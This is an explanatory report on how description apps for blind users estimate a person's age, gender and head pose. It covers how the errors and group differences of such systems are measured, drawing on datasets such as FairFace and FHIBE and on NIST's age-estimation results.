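# Bias and error in automated descriptions of people: age, gender and head pose

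## What do these systems say about a person, and how do they work it out?

A person-description system is software that turns a camera image of a person into words for its user. The user is often blind or has low vision, and hears the words through a phone or smart glasses. A typical description might be "a woman in her forties, facing left", which estimates the described person's age, gender and head direction. Engineers treat these as separate tasks, called age estimation, gender classification and head pose estimation, and each produces different kinds of error.

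People use this kind of software in everyday life. Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, gave 16 blind or low-vision adults a scene-description app for two weeks and asked them to record what they wanted from each photo. They mostly wanted to identify objects or understand their surroundings, but some took a photo to check whether anyone else was there.

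Software can produce the phrase about the woman in two ways. A dedicated pipeline passes the face through a series of small programs, each built for one job. A multimodal model, a general-purpose language model that also accepts images, writes the whole description by itself.

### The dedicated pipeline

A detector first scans the image and returns a rectangle for each face it finds, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Microsoft's *Detect faces with the Azure AI Vision service* shows similar output for whole people. One rectangle begins at the left edge of the picture, 56 pixels down, measures 101 by 189 pixels, and has a confidence of 0.947. The developer picks a cut-off, and the software discards anything that scores below it. If the detector misses a person, the user gets no description of them and isn't told that anyone was missed.

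Next the software cuts out the rectangle and locates a few landmarks, typically the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It rotates and scales the crop until the eyes are level and in a fixed position, because the networks that follow were trained on faces in that position. Cropping removes most of the other cues a sighted person uses to judge age, such as height, clothes, posture or a walking frame. Levelling the eyes also removes the tilt of the head, so a pose estimator has to work from the original crop, or the software has to add the tilt back afterwards.

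The prepared face then goes to the estimators. Some pipelines use a separate network for each task, while others combine two tasks in one network. OpenVINO's *age gender recognition retail 0013* documents an older network, distributed with Intel's toolkit for running neural networks, that estimates age and gender together. The network has about 2.1 million adjustable parameters, compared with billions in a multimodal model, and needs little computing power. The face must be at least 62 pixels wide and turned no more than 45 degrees to the side, up or down. The person must be between 18 and 75, since the training set contained no children. A network of this type can still return an age for a seven-year-old, so the developer has to add a check to prevent it.

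Ordinary code then puts these estimates into a sentence template with slots for gender, decade of age and direction. For example, an age of 44.2, a gender score of 0.91 and a head turned 38 degrees become "a woman in her forties, facing left", which a speech synthesiser reads aloud.

### An age, a score and three angles

Age estimation software produces an age in years, or an age band, from an image of a face. The most direct method is regression, in which the network outputs a single number and is trained to bring it as close as possible to the ages in the training data. Another method treats age as a choice among categories. These may be bands, such as 30 to 39, in which case the network scores each band and the software reports the band with the highest score.

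A third design has one category for every year of age and then averages across them. Packt's *Age gender and emotion recognition using deep learning models*, a programming tutorial, describes this approach under the name Deep EXpectation, or DEX. The network assigns a probability *p(a)* to each age *a*, and the estimate is the expected value:

estimated age = Σ *a* × *p(a)*

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.6 to age 38 and 0.4 to age 53. The estimate is 0.6 × 38 + 0.4 × 53 = 44. The user will hear "in her forties", although the network assigned no probability to any age in the forties. Real outputs are spread more smoothly across ages, but their average can still hide a wide or lopsided spread.

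Gender classification means assigning a face to a gender category, nearly always one of two. The network produces a score between 0 and 1, which engineers usually read as the probability of one category, say "woman". The software then compares the score with a threshold, usually 0.5, and labels the face "woman" if the score is above it and "man" if it is below. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would make the software label fewer men as women but more women as men. A single threshold allows only two answers, though the developer can add a middle range of scores for which the software assigns no category.

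Head pose is the direction of the head relative to the camera, given as three angles. Yaw is the turn to left or right, as in shaking the head; pitch is the movement up or down, as in nodding; roll is the tilt towards a shoulder. All three are zero when the person faces the camera with a level head. Some estimators take the landmarks found earlier and work out which rotation of a generic three-dimensional head would put its eyes, nose and mouth in those places. Newer estimators skip the landmarks and use a network trained to output the rotation from the image.

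Turning angles into words takes another rule, for instance that a yaw of more than 20 degrees counts as "facing left" or "facing right". The developer must also decide whether "left" means the left of the picture or the person's own left, because someone whose nose points towards the left edge of the picture has turned to their own right. The left of the picture is more useful to a user who holds the camera straight ahead, but the user can't tell from the phrase alone which meaning the developer chose.

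### Scoring the estimates

Testers measure how good an estimate is by comparing it with a reference label. For age, the label may be based on a recorded date of birth or on a human annotator's guess from the same photo. The annotator's guess gives the person's apparent age, which can differ a good deal from their recorded age.

Two averages then summarise the errors. The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average size of the errors, whatever their direction. The mean error keeps the plus and minus signs, and so shows whether a system guesses too high or too low overall. Here are five invented faces, with the same five estimates scored against both kinds of label:

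| Face | Recorded age | Annotator's guess | System's estimate | Error against recorded age | Error against annotator's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 27 | 29 | +5 | +2 |
| B | 37 | 36 | 35 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 45 | 43 | 44 | −1 | +1 |
| D | 58 | 54 | 52 | −6 | −2 |
| E | 71 | 65 | 60 | −11 | −5 |
| **MAE** | | | | **5.0** | **2.2** |
| **Mean error** | | | | **−3.0** | **−1.0** |

Against recorded ages, the five errors have sizes 5, 2, 1, 6 and 11, which add up to 25, so the MAE is 5.0 years. With their signs they add up to −15, so the mean error is −3.0 years, meaning the system underestimates age on average. However, it overestimates Face A's age by five years, and the oldest face accounts for most of the underestimation. A mean error near zero wouldn't show that the estimates were accurate, because one estimate ten years too high and another ten years too low cancel out.

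In the last column, the system's output is unchanged, but its MAE falls by more than half because the annotator also underestimated the ages of the older faces. A published MAE therefore means little unless the reader knows where the labels came from.

Gender is predicted as a category, so errors have no size to average, and testers report accuracy, the share of faces for which the predicted category matches the label. This label, too, may be an annotator's judgement or the gender the person states. For head pose, testers again report mean absolute error (MAE), in degrees, often averaged over yaw, pitch and roll.

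OpenVINO reports an average age error of 6.99 years and a gender accuracy of 95.80% for its small network, which means about one in 24 gender labels is wrong. A seven-year error can put a person in the wrong decade even when the estimate is near the middle of one. If the network estimates 44 and is off by seven years, the person is 37 or 51, so "in her forties" is wrong in both cases.

### A model that writes the whole sentence

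A multimodal model divides the picture into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and feeds these to a language model along with the user's question. The language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the image and the text so far, and selects one. The multimodal model has no face detector, age estimator or template in the sense described above.

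The model receives the whole scene, so clothes and surroundings can make the age it reports more or less accurate. Each word it chooses also affects later ones. After "woman", the text will use "her", and the wording about age may shift as well. Word selection usually involves some chance, so the description can vary. *AI in Action*, a comparison of five description tools by the British sight-loss charity Henshaws, warns that uploading the same image several times may produce slightly different descriptions.

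The template always fills its three slots, but a model writing free text doesn't have to give an age. It may write "a middle-aged woman", "a woman with grey hair" or "someone at a desk". To calculate a mean absolute error (MAE), a tester must first ask for a number or invent a rule that converts "middle-aged" into one.

Users can ask these tools for more detail, which is their main attraction but also a source of irritation. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a University of Maryland finding that Be My AI, one of the best-known description apps, often gives blind users a lengthy answer instead of the specific detail they need.

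### What the products offer

Microsoft's phone app Seeing AI has the longest record of giving explicit estimates. eWeek's *Microsoft Seeing AI App Helps Blind Users Experience World Around Them* reported that the app already described a person's approximate age, emotional state and facial features at its release in 2017. A 2024 version of Microsoft's App Store listing, *Seeing AI*, offered "an estimate of their age, gender, and expression" for people in view. AppGoblin's *Seeing AI*, a page on an app-statistics site, reproduces the same offer from a listing last updated in September 2025. Neither listing mentions which way a person is facing.

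Microsoft's website for its *Seeing AI* app currently highlights reading, describing photos and identifying products, and does not mention age or gender. Microsoft withdrew age and gender estimates from its general-purpose face-analysis service in 2022 but kept them for Seeing AI, according to a company statement quoted in Sixteen:Nine's *Microsoft’s Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements*.

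Seeing AI has added generative "rich" scene descriptions to its older functions, according to Disability World's *Assistive technology for blind people* (2026). A user can therefore point the app at a face and get a fixed set of estimates from one function and a paragraph of free text from another, and the two may not agree.

Be My AI uses OpenAI's models and belongs to Be My Eyes, a service that began by connecting blind people with sighted volunteers. During testing in 2023, OpenAI's software sometimes blurred faces or left out facial descriptions for privacy reasons. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes called this "frustrating and disappointing" for its users. The company's current help page, *Using Be My AI*, states that the app can describe pictures containing faces but cannot identify people or give "detailed information about them". It does not specify whether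 an approximate age counts as detailed information. Users in Illinois get no descriptions of faces because the company is wary of that state's biometric privacy law.

Other makers say less about how they describe strangers. Envision, which sells smart glasses for blind people and offers a phone app, has long let users teach the app a familiar face. In 2023 the American Foundation for the Blind gave the example of finding one's spouse in a large gathering. Recognizing a known person is a different task from estimating a stranger's age. For its newer conversational assistant, ally, Envision suggests questions such as whether there is an empty chair in view. Meta invites wearers of its AI glasses to say "describe what I'm seeing". ScribeMe, an independent app for people who are totally blind, runs on the same glasses and gives a continuous commentary. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur’s AI app helps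 others ‘see’ the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) reports that it has thousands of users in 140 countries.

Google followed on October 1, 2026 with Guided Vision, a mode of its Gemini assistant for blind and low-vision users of Android phones. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) lists five kinds of task that Google advertises: reading fine print, finding objects, matching colours and patterns, exploring a space, and conversing in several languages. The list doesn't include describing people. But *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that users can ask follow-up questions about whatever is on camera, and the list doesn't establish how the model will answer questions about a person. Seeing AI's store text is thus unusual in naming age and gender outright. In the conversational products, the description of a stranger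 depends largely on the model, the maker's restrictions and the wording of the question.

### What drops out before the user hears it

Suppose a gender classifier gives one face a score of 0.99 for "woman" and another a score of 0.55. Both scores exceed 0.5, so the user hears the same sentence for each and can't tell how high the score was. If the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the classifier is right, "woman" will be wrong for about one in 100 faces scored at 0.99 and about 45 in 100 scored at 0.55. A third face with a score of 0.49 is called a "man", on evidence barely different from the second. Good calibration is also a generous assumption, since neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers.

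Age and head pose lose detail in the same way. Age estimates of 39.6 and 40.4 differ by less than a year but become "thirties" and "forties", while 40.4 and 49.5 both become "forties". Under the 20-degree rule, a slight turn of the head and a full profile are both "facing left".

Some of this loss can happen before the app's own code runs, because an app can't recover the confidence score if the service returns only a label. *The Face API*, a training video about an earlier version of Microsoft's face-analysis service, lists age, gender, head pose and glasses among the attributes a developer could request, and mentions a confidence level for the emotions.

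A multimodal model assigns probabilities to pieces of text at every step, but the user normally receives only the finished answer. The model selects a phrase like "appears to be" the same way as any other, so although the phrase may sound like a measure of doubt, it need not correspond to a low probability for the word "woman". Disability World notes that invented details come in the "same fluent, certain tone" as correct ones.

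Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) describes the app's results as "probabilistic outputs" whose accuracy varies with where and how someone uses the app, and makes the user responsible for judging the risk. This warning covers the app as a whole, so a user who hears it announce a woman still doesn't know whether its confidence was 0.99 or 0.55.

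## How are differences in accuracy between groups measured?

A system's average error doesn't show whose age or gender it gets wrong. OpenVINO's small network gives about one face in 24 the wrong gender label, and those errors could be spread evenly across groups or fall mostly on one group, such as older women. Testers check this with a fairness benchmark, which has four parts: images of many people, a reference label for each image, a group label for each person, and a measure that summarises how the errors differ between groups. Testers must choose each part, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same software.

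### Where the faces come from

Most of the faces in older benchmarks come from the web. IMDB-WIKI has about 500,000 faces from the film site IMDb and from Wikipedia. Its creators, who also developed the DEX method of age estimation, calculated each age from the person's date of birth and the date of the photo, so a misdated photo is labelled with the wrong age. UTKFace has about 20,000 faces from two earlier collections and from web searches. Its creators used DEX to produce the labels and had a person check them, so testers who use UTKFace score age estimators against labels that another age estimator helped produce. Adience has about 26,000 photos that people uploaded to Flickr, mostly from their phones. Its labels are eight age bands with gaps between them, such as 25 to 32 and 38 to 43.

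Faces like these aren't a fair sample of the public. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) point out in *FairFace* that politicians may be older and actors more attractive than most people, and that professionals usually take their pictures. A web search for "Asian boy" may return only stereotypical faces. They also found that most existing collections were dominated by White faces. To build their own set, also called FairFace, they labelled 7,125 faces drawn at random from a huge Flickr archive. They used these to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photos, then adjusted how many they drew from each country. The finished set has 108,501 faces in seven race groups of roughly similar size.

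Meta's Casual Conversations and Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) were made with people who had agreed to take part. Casual Conversations is a set of videos in two versions. Everyone in the first was in North America. The second covers Asia, Latin America and North America, but includes nobody from Africa or Europe. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, which contains photos from 81 countries and areas. Nearly 45% of the photos are from Africa.

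| Collection | Source | Size | Consent of the people shown | Age label | Gender label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | Flickr | about 26,000 photos | no | band judged by annotators | judged by annotators |
| IMDB-WIKI | IMDb, Wikipedia | about 500,000 faces | no | calculated from date of birth and photo date | from the person's profile |
| UTKFace | older collections, web searches | about 20,000 faces | no | software estimate checked by a person | software estimate checked by a person |
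| FairFace | mostly Flickr | 108,501 faces | no | band agreed by crowd workers | agreed by crowd workers |
| Casual Conversations | videos made for the project | v1: 45,186 videos, 3,011 people; v2: 26,467 videos, 5,567 people | yes | stated by the person | stated by the person |
| FHIBE | participants' own photos | 10,318 photos, 1,981 people | yes, and they can withdraw it | stated by the person | pronouns stated by the person |

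The collection sizes in such tables are uncertain. *About Face* (2021), a survey of facial recognition testing, found that the number of images given on a collection's website can differ from the number in its paper, and that later studies sometimes give a third figure.

Xiang and colleagues reviewed the collections that researchers use for fairness tests and found only four that mention consent. The creators of seven well-known collections have withdrawn them, though other datasets still contain copies. Kärkkäinen and Joo used only photos with Creative Commons licences, but these licences cover the photographer's rights and don't show that the people pictured agreed to let anyone analyse their faces.

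Asking people costs far more than scraping faces, and scraped faces remain in use. Sony's contractors collected 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, and the researchers kept 10,318 of them, at a cost of about $30 per image kept. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform added around $450,000. *FairLens* (September 2026), a fairness benchmark for multimodal models, consists of questions about 1,505 UTKFace images of people aged 65 or under and reuses UTKFace's labels for age, gender and race.

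Photos collected with consent also tend to be less realistic. People who submit photos of themselves tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, and Xiang and colleagues found that many models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped images. The second version of Casual Conversations is even less varied, showing heads and shoulders, mostly indoors, facing the camera. A blind user who points a phone towards a voice will often take a worse picture than those in either dataset, so the error rates measured on these datasets are probably lower than that user would experience.

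### Whose answer counts as right

Using annotators' guesses instead of recorded ages, which changed the MAE for the five invented faces, can also hide an error gap between two groups. Suppose everyone in both groups is 50, and the system and the annotators both estimate 48 for everyone in the first group and 42 for everyone in the second. The MAE against recorded ages is 2 years for the first group and 8 for the second, a gap of 6 years. The MAE against the annotators' guesses is zero for both groups, because the system and the annotators make the same mistakes. This can easily happen in practice, since networks often learn from annotators' labels.

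The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face software, uses recorded ages. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues ran NIST's tests on more than eleven million government photos, taken for visas, at border crossings, in immigration offices and after arrests. Three of the four sets include full dates of birth, and the arrest photos include only the year of birth. No public collection is nearly as large. But outsiders can't inspect the images, and Xiang and colleagues note that government collections, too, often lack informed consent.

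Whether recorded age or apparent age is the better label depends on what the description is for. A shop assistant checking whether a customer may buy alcohol needs the customer's actual age. A blind person who asks what a stranger looks like may want to know what a sighted companion would say, and for that question apparent age is the right standard. An MAE against recorded ages would then count some good descriptions as errors.

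Whether a test can detect some gender errors depends on how people are labelled. If an annotator labels a transgender woman "man" and the system also outputs "man", the test counts the output as correct. Scored against her stated gender, the same output is an error. Any two-category classifier gives a non-binary person a wrong label, but a benchmark with two guessed categories cannot record this error. FHIBE has six pronoun categories. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because people are more likely to share their pronouns publicly. The two don't always match, so pronouns are only an approximate guide to stated gender.

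The way guesses are collected also affects measured accuracy. Kärkkäinen and Joo showed each FairFace image to three crowd workers and accepted any answer that two of them gave. If all three disagreed, they showed the image to three new workers, and they discarded it if those workers disagreed too. They then trained a model on these labels and rechecked by hand the images on which the model and the workers differed. These steps remove many careless mistakes, but they also remove some of the faces that people find hardest to judge and leave in place any error that the workers and the model share. Both effects make a classifier look more accurate on FairFace than it would be on unselected faces. FairFace also gives ages in bands rather than years, so testers can't use it to calculate an exact MAE.

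Some labels come from software. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that both human workers and programs inferred age and gender in IBM's Diversity in Faces, a 2019 set of a million Flickr photos. Programs can disagree widely. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) ran two popular classifiers on the same 79,902 faces from the web. The one trained on FairFace labelled 57 to 61% of them male, and the other, DeepFace, labelled more than 70% male. If a tester used these programs to sort people into groups before measuring errors, roughly one face in ten would change group depending on the program.

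### Skin type, race or place of birth

Official records exist for age and sex, but testers checking whether software works equally well for people of different ethnic backgrounds have to decide what to record, and they disagree sharply about it.

Many studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types, from very pale to very dark. The best-known example is the Gender Shades image set, which sorts members of parliament by skin type. Hanaoka and colleagues refused to use the scale for three reasons. First, it doesn't measure skin pigmentation accurately, since dermatologists devised it to describe how easily skin burns in the sun. Second, a dermatologist is supposed to determine the type by examining the patient. A photo is a poor substitute, because the colour of the light is usually unknown, and camera and screen settings also change how skin looks. Third, and most important to them,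 skin tone is only one of many features that a neural network can use. Cheekbones, jaws, noses, lips and eyelids also differ between populations, and a table sorted by skin type can't show whether any of them caused the errors.

Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*, explain why a photo can't settle the matter. The brightness of each point on a face is, roughly, a product:

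brightness in the image = reflectance of the skin × light falling on it

If the light on a face doubles and the skin's reflectance halves, the image stays the same. A photo of a dark-skinned person in bright light can therefore match one of a light-skinned person in dim light, and an annotator who sees only the cropped face cannot tell them apart. Seeing the rest of the scene helps because it contains clues about the lighting.

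Feng and colleagues replace Fitzpatrick types with the Individual Typology Angle, or ITA, which a program calculates from the colour of the skin:

ITA = arctan((*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*) × 180/π

Here *L*\* is lightness and *b*\* is the position between blue and yellow. Skin with *L*\* = 70 and *b*\* = 15 has an ITA of 53 degrees, and darker skin has a lower value. The formula removes the need for an annotator's judgement, but the result still depends on lighting. If a dimmer room lowers *L*\* to 55 and leaves *b*\* unchanged, the same person's ITA falls to 18 degrees. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by using head scans made under uniform light, but testers working with ordinary photos don't have such scans.

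The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google published in 2022, has ten shades and covers darker skin in finer steps. It meets NIST's first objection because it describes skin colour directly, not sunburn. The other two objections still apply. Lighting causes annotators the same trouble with ten shades as with six, and the label still describes only skin tone.

Kärkkäinen and Joo prefer race categories to skin colour, because skin colour measured in their own images couldn't separate many of the groups, for instance East Asian from White. But if annotators assign the race categories, they must be able to tell them apart by sight. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), Wei, Gulati and colleagues asked 19 people to sort faces by race. The participants identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89 to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and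 Middle Eastern faces with one another. The classifier trained on FairFace also did noticeably worse on Latino and Indian faces, so Wei and colleagues merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern into "Others". This made the labels more stable but hid any difference between the merged groups. *About Face* notes that DiveFace, a dataset meant for training unbiased recognition software, divides people into only three ethnic groups.

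NIST's solution is to use the country of birth in the government's records. Hanaoka and colleagues grouped 34 countries into six regions: East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South-East Asia and South Asia. With this method nobody has to classify people by their faces, but the researchers acknowledge two flaws. A country can contain many ethnic groups (Nigeria has Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many others), and some people's ancestors came from another continent. To limit the second problem, they left out countries with a lot of intercontinental immigration, such as the United States, Britain and France. The results therefore can't show directly how well an algorithm works for Black Americans or British Asians, whom users of English-language description apps are likely to meet.

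Skin tone still matters. Cameras often expose dark skin badly, and Hanaoka and colleagues accept that this has caused errors in face recognition. But they add that many recognition algorithms wrongly match different people more often when those people come from West Africa or China, a pattern that skin tone doesn't explain. Since labels for skin tone and for race or ancestry capture different causes, the best option is to record both kinds, as FHIBE does. It uses six skin types and, in place of race, self-reported ancestry. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, participants had to name a region, could add a subregion, and could choose more than one.

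### From many error rates to one number

Testers measure the error for each group separately, then compare the results. The worst-group error is the error for the group with the highest error. The error gap is the difference in error between two groups, often the groups with the highest and lowest error. Both measures use ordinary units, such as years or percentage points, and are easy to interpret.

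The Gini coefficient has no units. Economists use it to measure inequality of income, and Hanaoka and colleagues apply it to errors. For *M* groups with error rates *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and a mean error rate of μ, they define it as

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*M*(*M* − 1)μ)

The top of the fraction adds up the differences in error rate between all pairs of groups, counting each pair twice. *G* is 0 if every group has the same error rate and 1 if all the errors are in a single group. With only two groups, *G* is the gap between their error rates divided by twice the mean of those rates.

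Suppose system A has error rates of 0.5% for men and 1% for women. The gap is 0.5 percentage points and twice the mean is 1.5, so *G* = 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. System B has error rates of 20% for men and 25% for women, so *G* = 5 / 45 = 0.11. B's *G* is a third of A's, so B counts as more equal, although its gap is ten times as large and its error rate for women is 25 times as high.

| Measure | System A (0.5% and 1%) | System B (20% and 25%) | Which looks fairer? |
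|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group error | 1% | 25% | A |
| Error gap | 0.5 points | 5 points | A |
| Gini coefficient of the errors | 0.33 | 0.11 | B |
| Maximum accuracy disparity | 0.002 | 0.028 | A |

The last row is Kärkkäinen and Joo's measure, the logarithm (here to base 10) of the highest group accuracy divided by the lowest. Like the Gini, it depends on ratios, but it uses accuracies instead of errors. If one group's accuracy is 99.5% and another's is 99%, their accuracies are almost the same, but the second group's error rate is twice the first's. So the ranking of the two systems reverses depending on whether the tester uses accuracies or error rates.

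NIST's results contain a real case. Under a "Challenge 25" policy, shop staff ask for identification from anyone who looks younger than 25. Hanaoka and colleagues counted how often each algorithm estimated that a 17-year-old man was 25 or over, which would let him through without a check:

| Algorithm | East Africa | East Asia | Eastern Europe | South Asia | South-East Asia | West Africa | Gini |
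|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3% | 0.75 |
| hzailu-001 | 55% | 34% | 44% | 68% | 53% | 67% | 0.15 |

The first algorithm, from the French company Idemia, has a Gini of 0.75, one of the worst in NIST's list, but its worst-group error is only 3%. The second has a Gini of 0.15, one of the best, but fails for at least a third of the young men from every region. Someone choosing by Gini alone would pick the second algorithm, even though it estimates that two in three 17-year-olds from South Asia are 25 or older.

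The Gini is more useful for comparing algorithms that make about the same number of errors. On the same test, cyberlink-001 and roc-001 have average errors of 3.2% and 3.7% across the six regions, but their Ginis are 0.22 and 0.45. The higher Gini reflects a real difference, since the worst-group errors are 5% and 8%. Another remedy is to combine equality and accuracy in one score. Feng and colleagues, who tested programs that estimate skin colour, add the average error to the standard deviation of the group errors. One program had a smaller spread between groups than another (12.1 against 17.6) but a much larger average error (35.2 against 21.4). The combined score correctly ranks it as worse.

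For age, the gap in mean absolute error (MAE) between groups can mislead, because MAE ignores whether estimates are too high or too low. If a system makes every woman five years too old and every man five years too young, both groups have an MAE of 5 years and the gap is zero. The mean errors are +5 and −5 years, so the system estimates women to be ten years older than men of the same age.

### Small groups and chance

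All these measures treat the error rate of each group as a known quantity, when it is really an estimate from a sample. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 faces wrong. The observed rate is 10%, but another 100 people from the same group might produce 6 errors or 15. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples. A good choice for error rates is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p* among *n* faces, its two ends are

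(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 10 errors in 100 faces, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%, so the true error rate could plausibly be little more than half the observed 10%, or nearly twice it. For 100 errors in 1,000 faces, the interval narrows to between 8.3% and 12.0%.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use a simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It works well for their smaller sample of 37,331 faces, where the margin is about half a percentage point at most, but it is unreliable for small groups. If a classifier makes no errors on nine faces, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the classifier could never fail, while the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0 to 30%.

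Dividing FHIBE by age group, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin type produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, and the smallest have only one. Many of the images are also repeat photos of the same people, and six photos of one man provide much less information about other men than photos of six different men would. The confidence interval for a group with repeat photos should therefore be wider than one based on the number of images alone.

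Comparing many groups can also exaggerate differences in accuracy, because the highest and lowest measured error rates partly reflect chance. If a classifier had a true error rate of exactly 10% for each of 20 groups of 100 people, a typical test would show about 16 errors in the worst group and about 5 in the best, a gap of 11 percentage points despite identical true rates. Xiang and colleagues found that groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry differed much more than groups defined by only one of these. That may well be a real effect, but chance alone would widen the gap somewhat, because combining labels creates more groups with fewer people in each.

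When they looked for the best and worst groups, they took precautions. They left out groups with fewer than ten people and applied a stricter test of significance, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Even so, the answer depended on the software. One face detector, RetinaFace, did best on women of Asian ancestry with the lightest skin type and worst on men of African ancestry with the second-lightest. Another, MTCNN, did best on women of African ancestry with that same second-lightest type and worst on men of European ancestry with a medium one. (The groups are by pronoun, "she" or "he".)

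Chance also affects the Gini. Most of Idemia's Gini of 0.75 comes from its 3% rate for West Africa, which NIST reports with a range of ±2 points. If that rate were 1% and the other five stayed the same, the Gini would be 0.54; at 5% it would be 0.82.

A larger sample reduces these errors but doesn't correct for other differences between the groups. Seventeen-year-olds pass for 25 far more often than fourteen-year-olds do, so if the boys from one region happen to be older, the algorithm will seem less accurate for that region. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore report results for each year of age separately. Such differences can also reverse a finding. Xiang and colleagues tested programs that detect people in photos and found higher accuracy for darker skin, whereas FACET, an earlier benchmark of about 32,000 images, had shown the opposite. They traced much of the disagreement to how people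 appeared in the photos, such as whether they were lying down, hugging someone or partly hidden. When they repeated the comparison for one detector using only images in which most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference between skin tones.

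## How far off are age estimates, and for whom?

The most accurate commercial software now misses an adult's recorded age by about three years on average when given a good portrait. Many products do worse, and most make larger errors for women than men and for older people than younger people. The best evidence comes from NIST's continuing evaluation, which scores algorithms against birth dates in government records.

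### How NIST runs the test

Any developer can take part in NIST's evaluation for free. According to NIST, developers may submit a new algorithm at most once every four months. They send compiled code, which NIST runs on its own machines without asking how it works or which faces the developer trained it on. The August 2025 edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues covers 33 algorithms from 20 developers, two of them Czech universities and the rest companies. A label such as innovatrics-001 combines the developer's name with a serial number.

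| Photographs | Number | Ages | How officials took them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | 0–99 | at US consulates in Mexico; a minority are photos of paper prints |
| Arrest | 1.5 million | 17–99 | with standard police equipment in the United States |
| Immigration office | 1.1 million | 14–98 | at an interview, with controlled lighting, a plain background and no glasses |
| Border | 2.7 million | 14–91 | with a webcam, in a hurry |

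NIST's first test, in 2014, used the same visa photographs, so the results of the two tests can be compared. The immigration-office photographs are the most useful for comparing groups. They show people from many countries under nearly the same conditions, so a difference between two groups is less likely to come from the camera or the room.

The algorithms could skip a photograph instead of estimating an age, but they almost never did. On the immigration-office photographs, the highest failure rate was 0.2%. Developers therefore did not improve their averages by leaving out difficult faces.

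### Progress on the same photographs

In 2014 the best algorithm had an MAE of 4.3 years on the visa photographs and came within five years of the recorded age for 67% of them. By May 2024 the best algorithm, from the American company Incode, had an MAE of 3.1 years. By August 2025 the best was from Regula, which makes identity-checking software, with an MAE of 2.6 years. Half of Regula's estimates were within 1.9 years of the recorded age.

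Age estimation has improved since 2014, but nine of the 33 new algorithms had a larger average error than that year's leader. Hanaoka and colleagues also compared the new algorithms with the 2014 leader one photograph at a time, and even the most successful gave a closer estimate on only 67% of the photographs.

Some of those nine did badly because the visa set includes children. ROC's roc-001 is among the best algorithms for adults, but its MAE for babies under one was 7.8 years, and Jumio's was 18.4 years. These errors are overestimates, since a baby's age can hardly be underestimated, and Jumio's algorithm typically estimated that the babies were young adults. Incode's first algorithm missed babies' ages by only about four months. A developer who builds a description app around an adult-only estimator needs a separate way to recognise children.

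All the visa applicants applied in Mexico, so the fall in error from 4.3 to 2.6 years doesn't show that estimates improved as much for other populations. It also doesn't show how accurate a phone app would be, since Regula's software takes up about 310 megabytes and needs 0.8 seconds per image on one core of a server chip. The small OpenVINO network is much lighter, and its published average error is 7 years, though that was measured on different photographs.

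### Women and older adults

The next table gives the MAE, in years, on the immigration-office photographs for six of the algorithms. The last row is the median of all 33, calculated from NIST's results.

| Algorithm | Women 18–30 | Men 18–30 | Women 31–50 | Men 31–50 | Women 51–80 | Men 51–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| incode-001 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
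| innovatrics-001 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| viante-000 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| yoti-001 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| youverse-000 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 9.7 |
| **Median of 33** | **3.4** | **2.9** | **4.1** | **3.4** | **4.8** | **4.1** |

The error is larger for women than for men in 28 of the 33 algorithms at ages 18 to 30, in 30 of them at ages 31 to 50, and in 25 at ages 51 to 80. The gap is usually less than a year. For several algorithms, it is widest at ages 31 to 50. In that age group, neurotechnology-000 has an error of 7.9 years for women and 5.7 for men.

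Age usually makes more difference than sex. For both sexes, the median error is more than a year larger at ages 51 to 80 than at 18 to 30. But Incode's newer algorithm is slightly more accurate for older women than for young women, and yoti-001 is nearly a year more accurate for older women. Among young adults, Viante's algorithm has a larger error for men than for women, the reverse of the usual gap.

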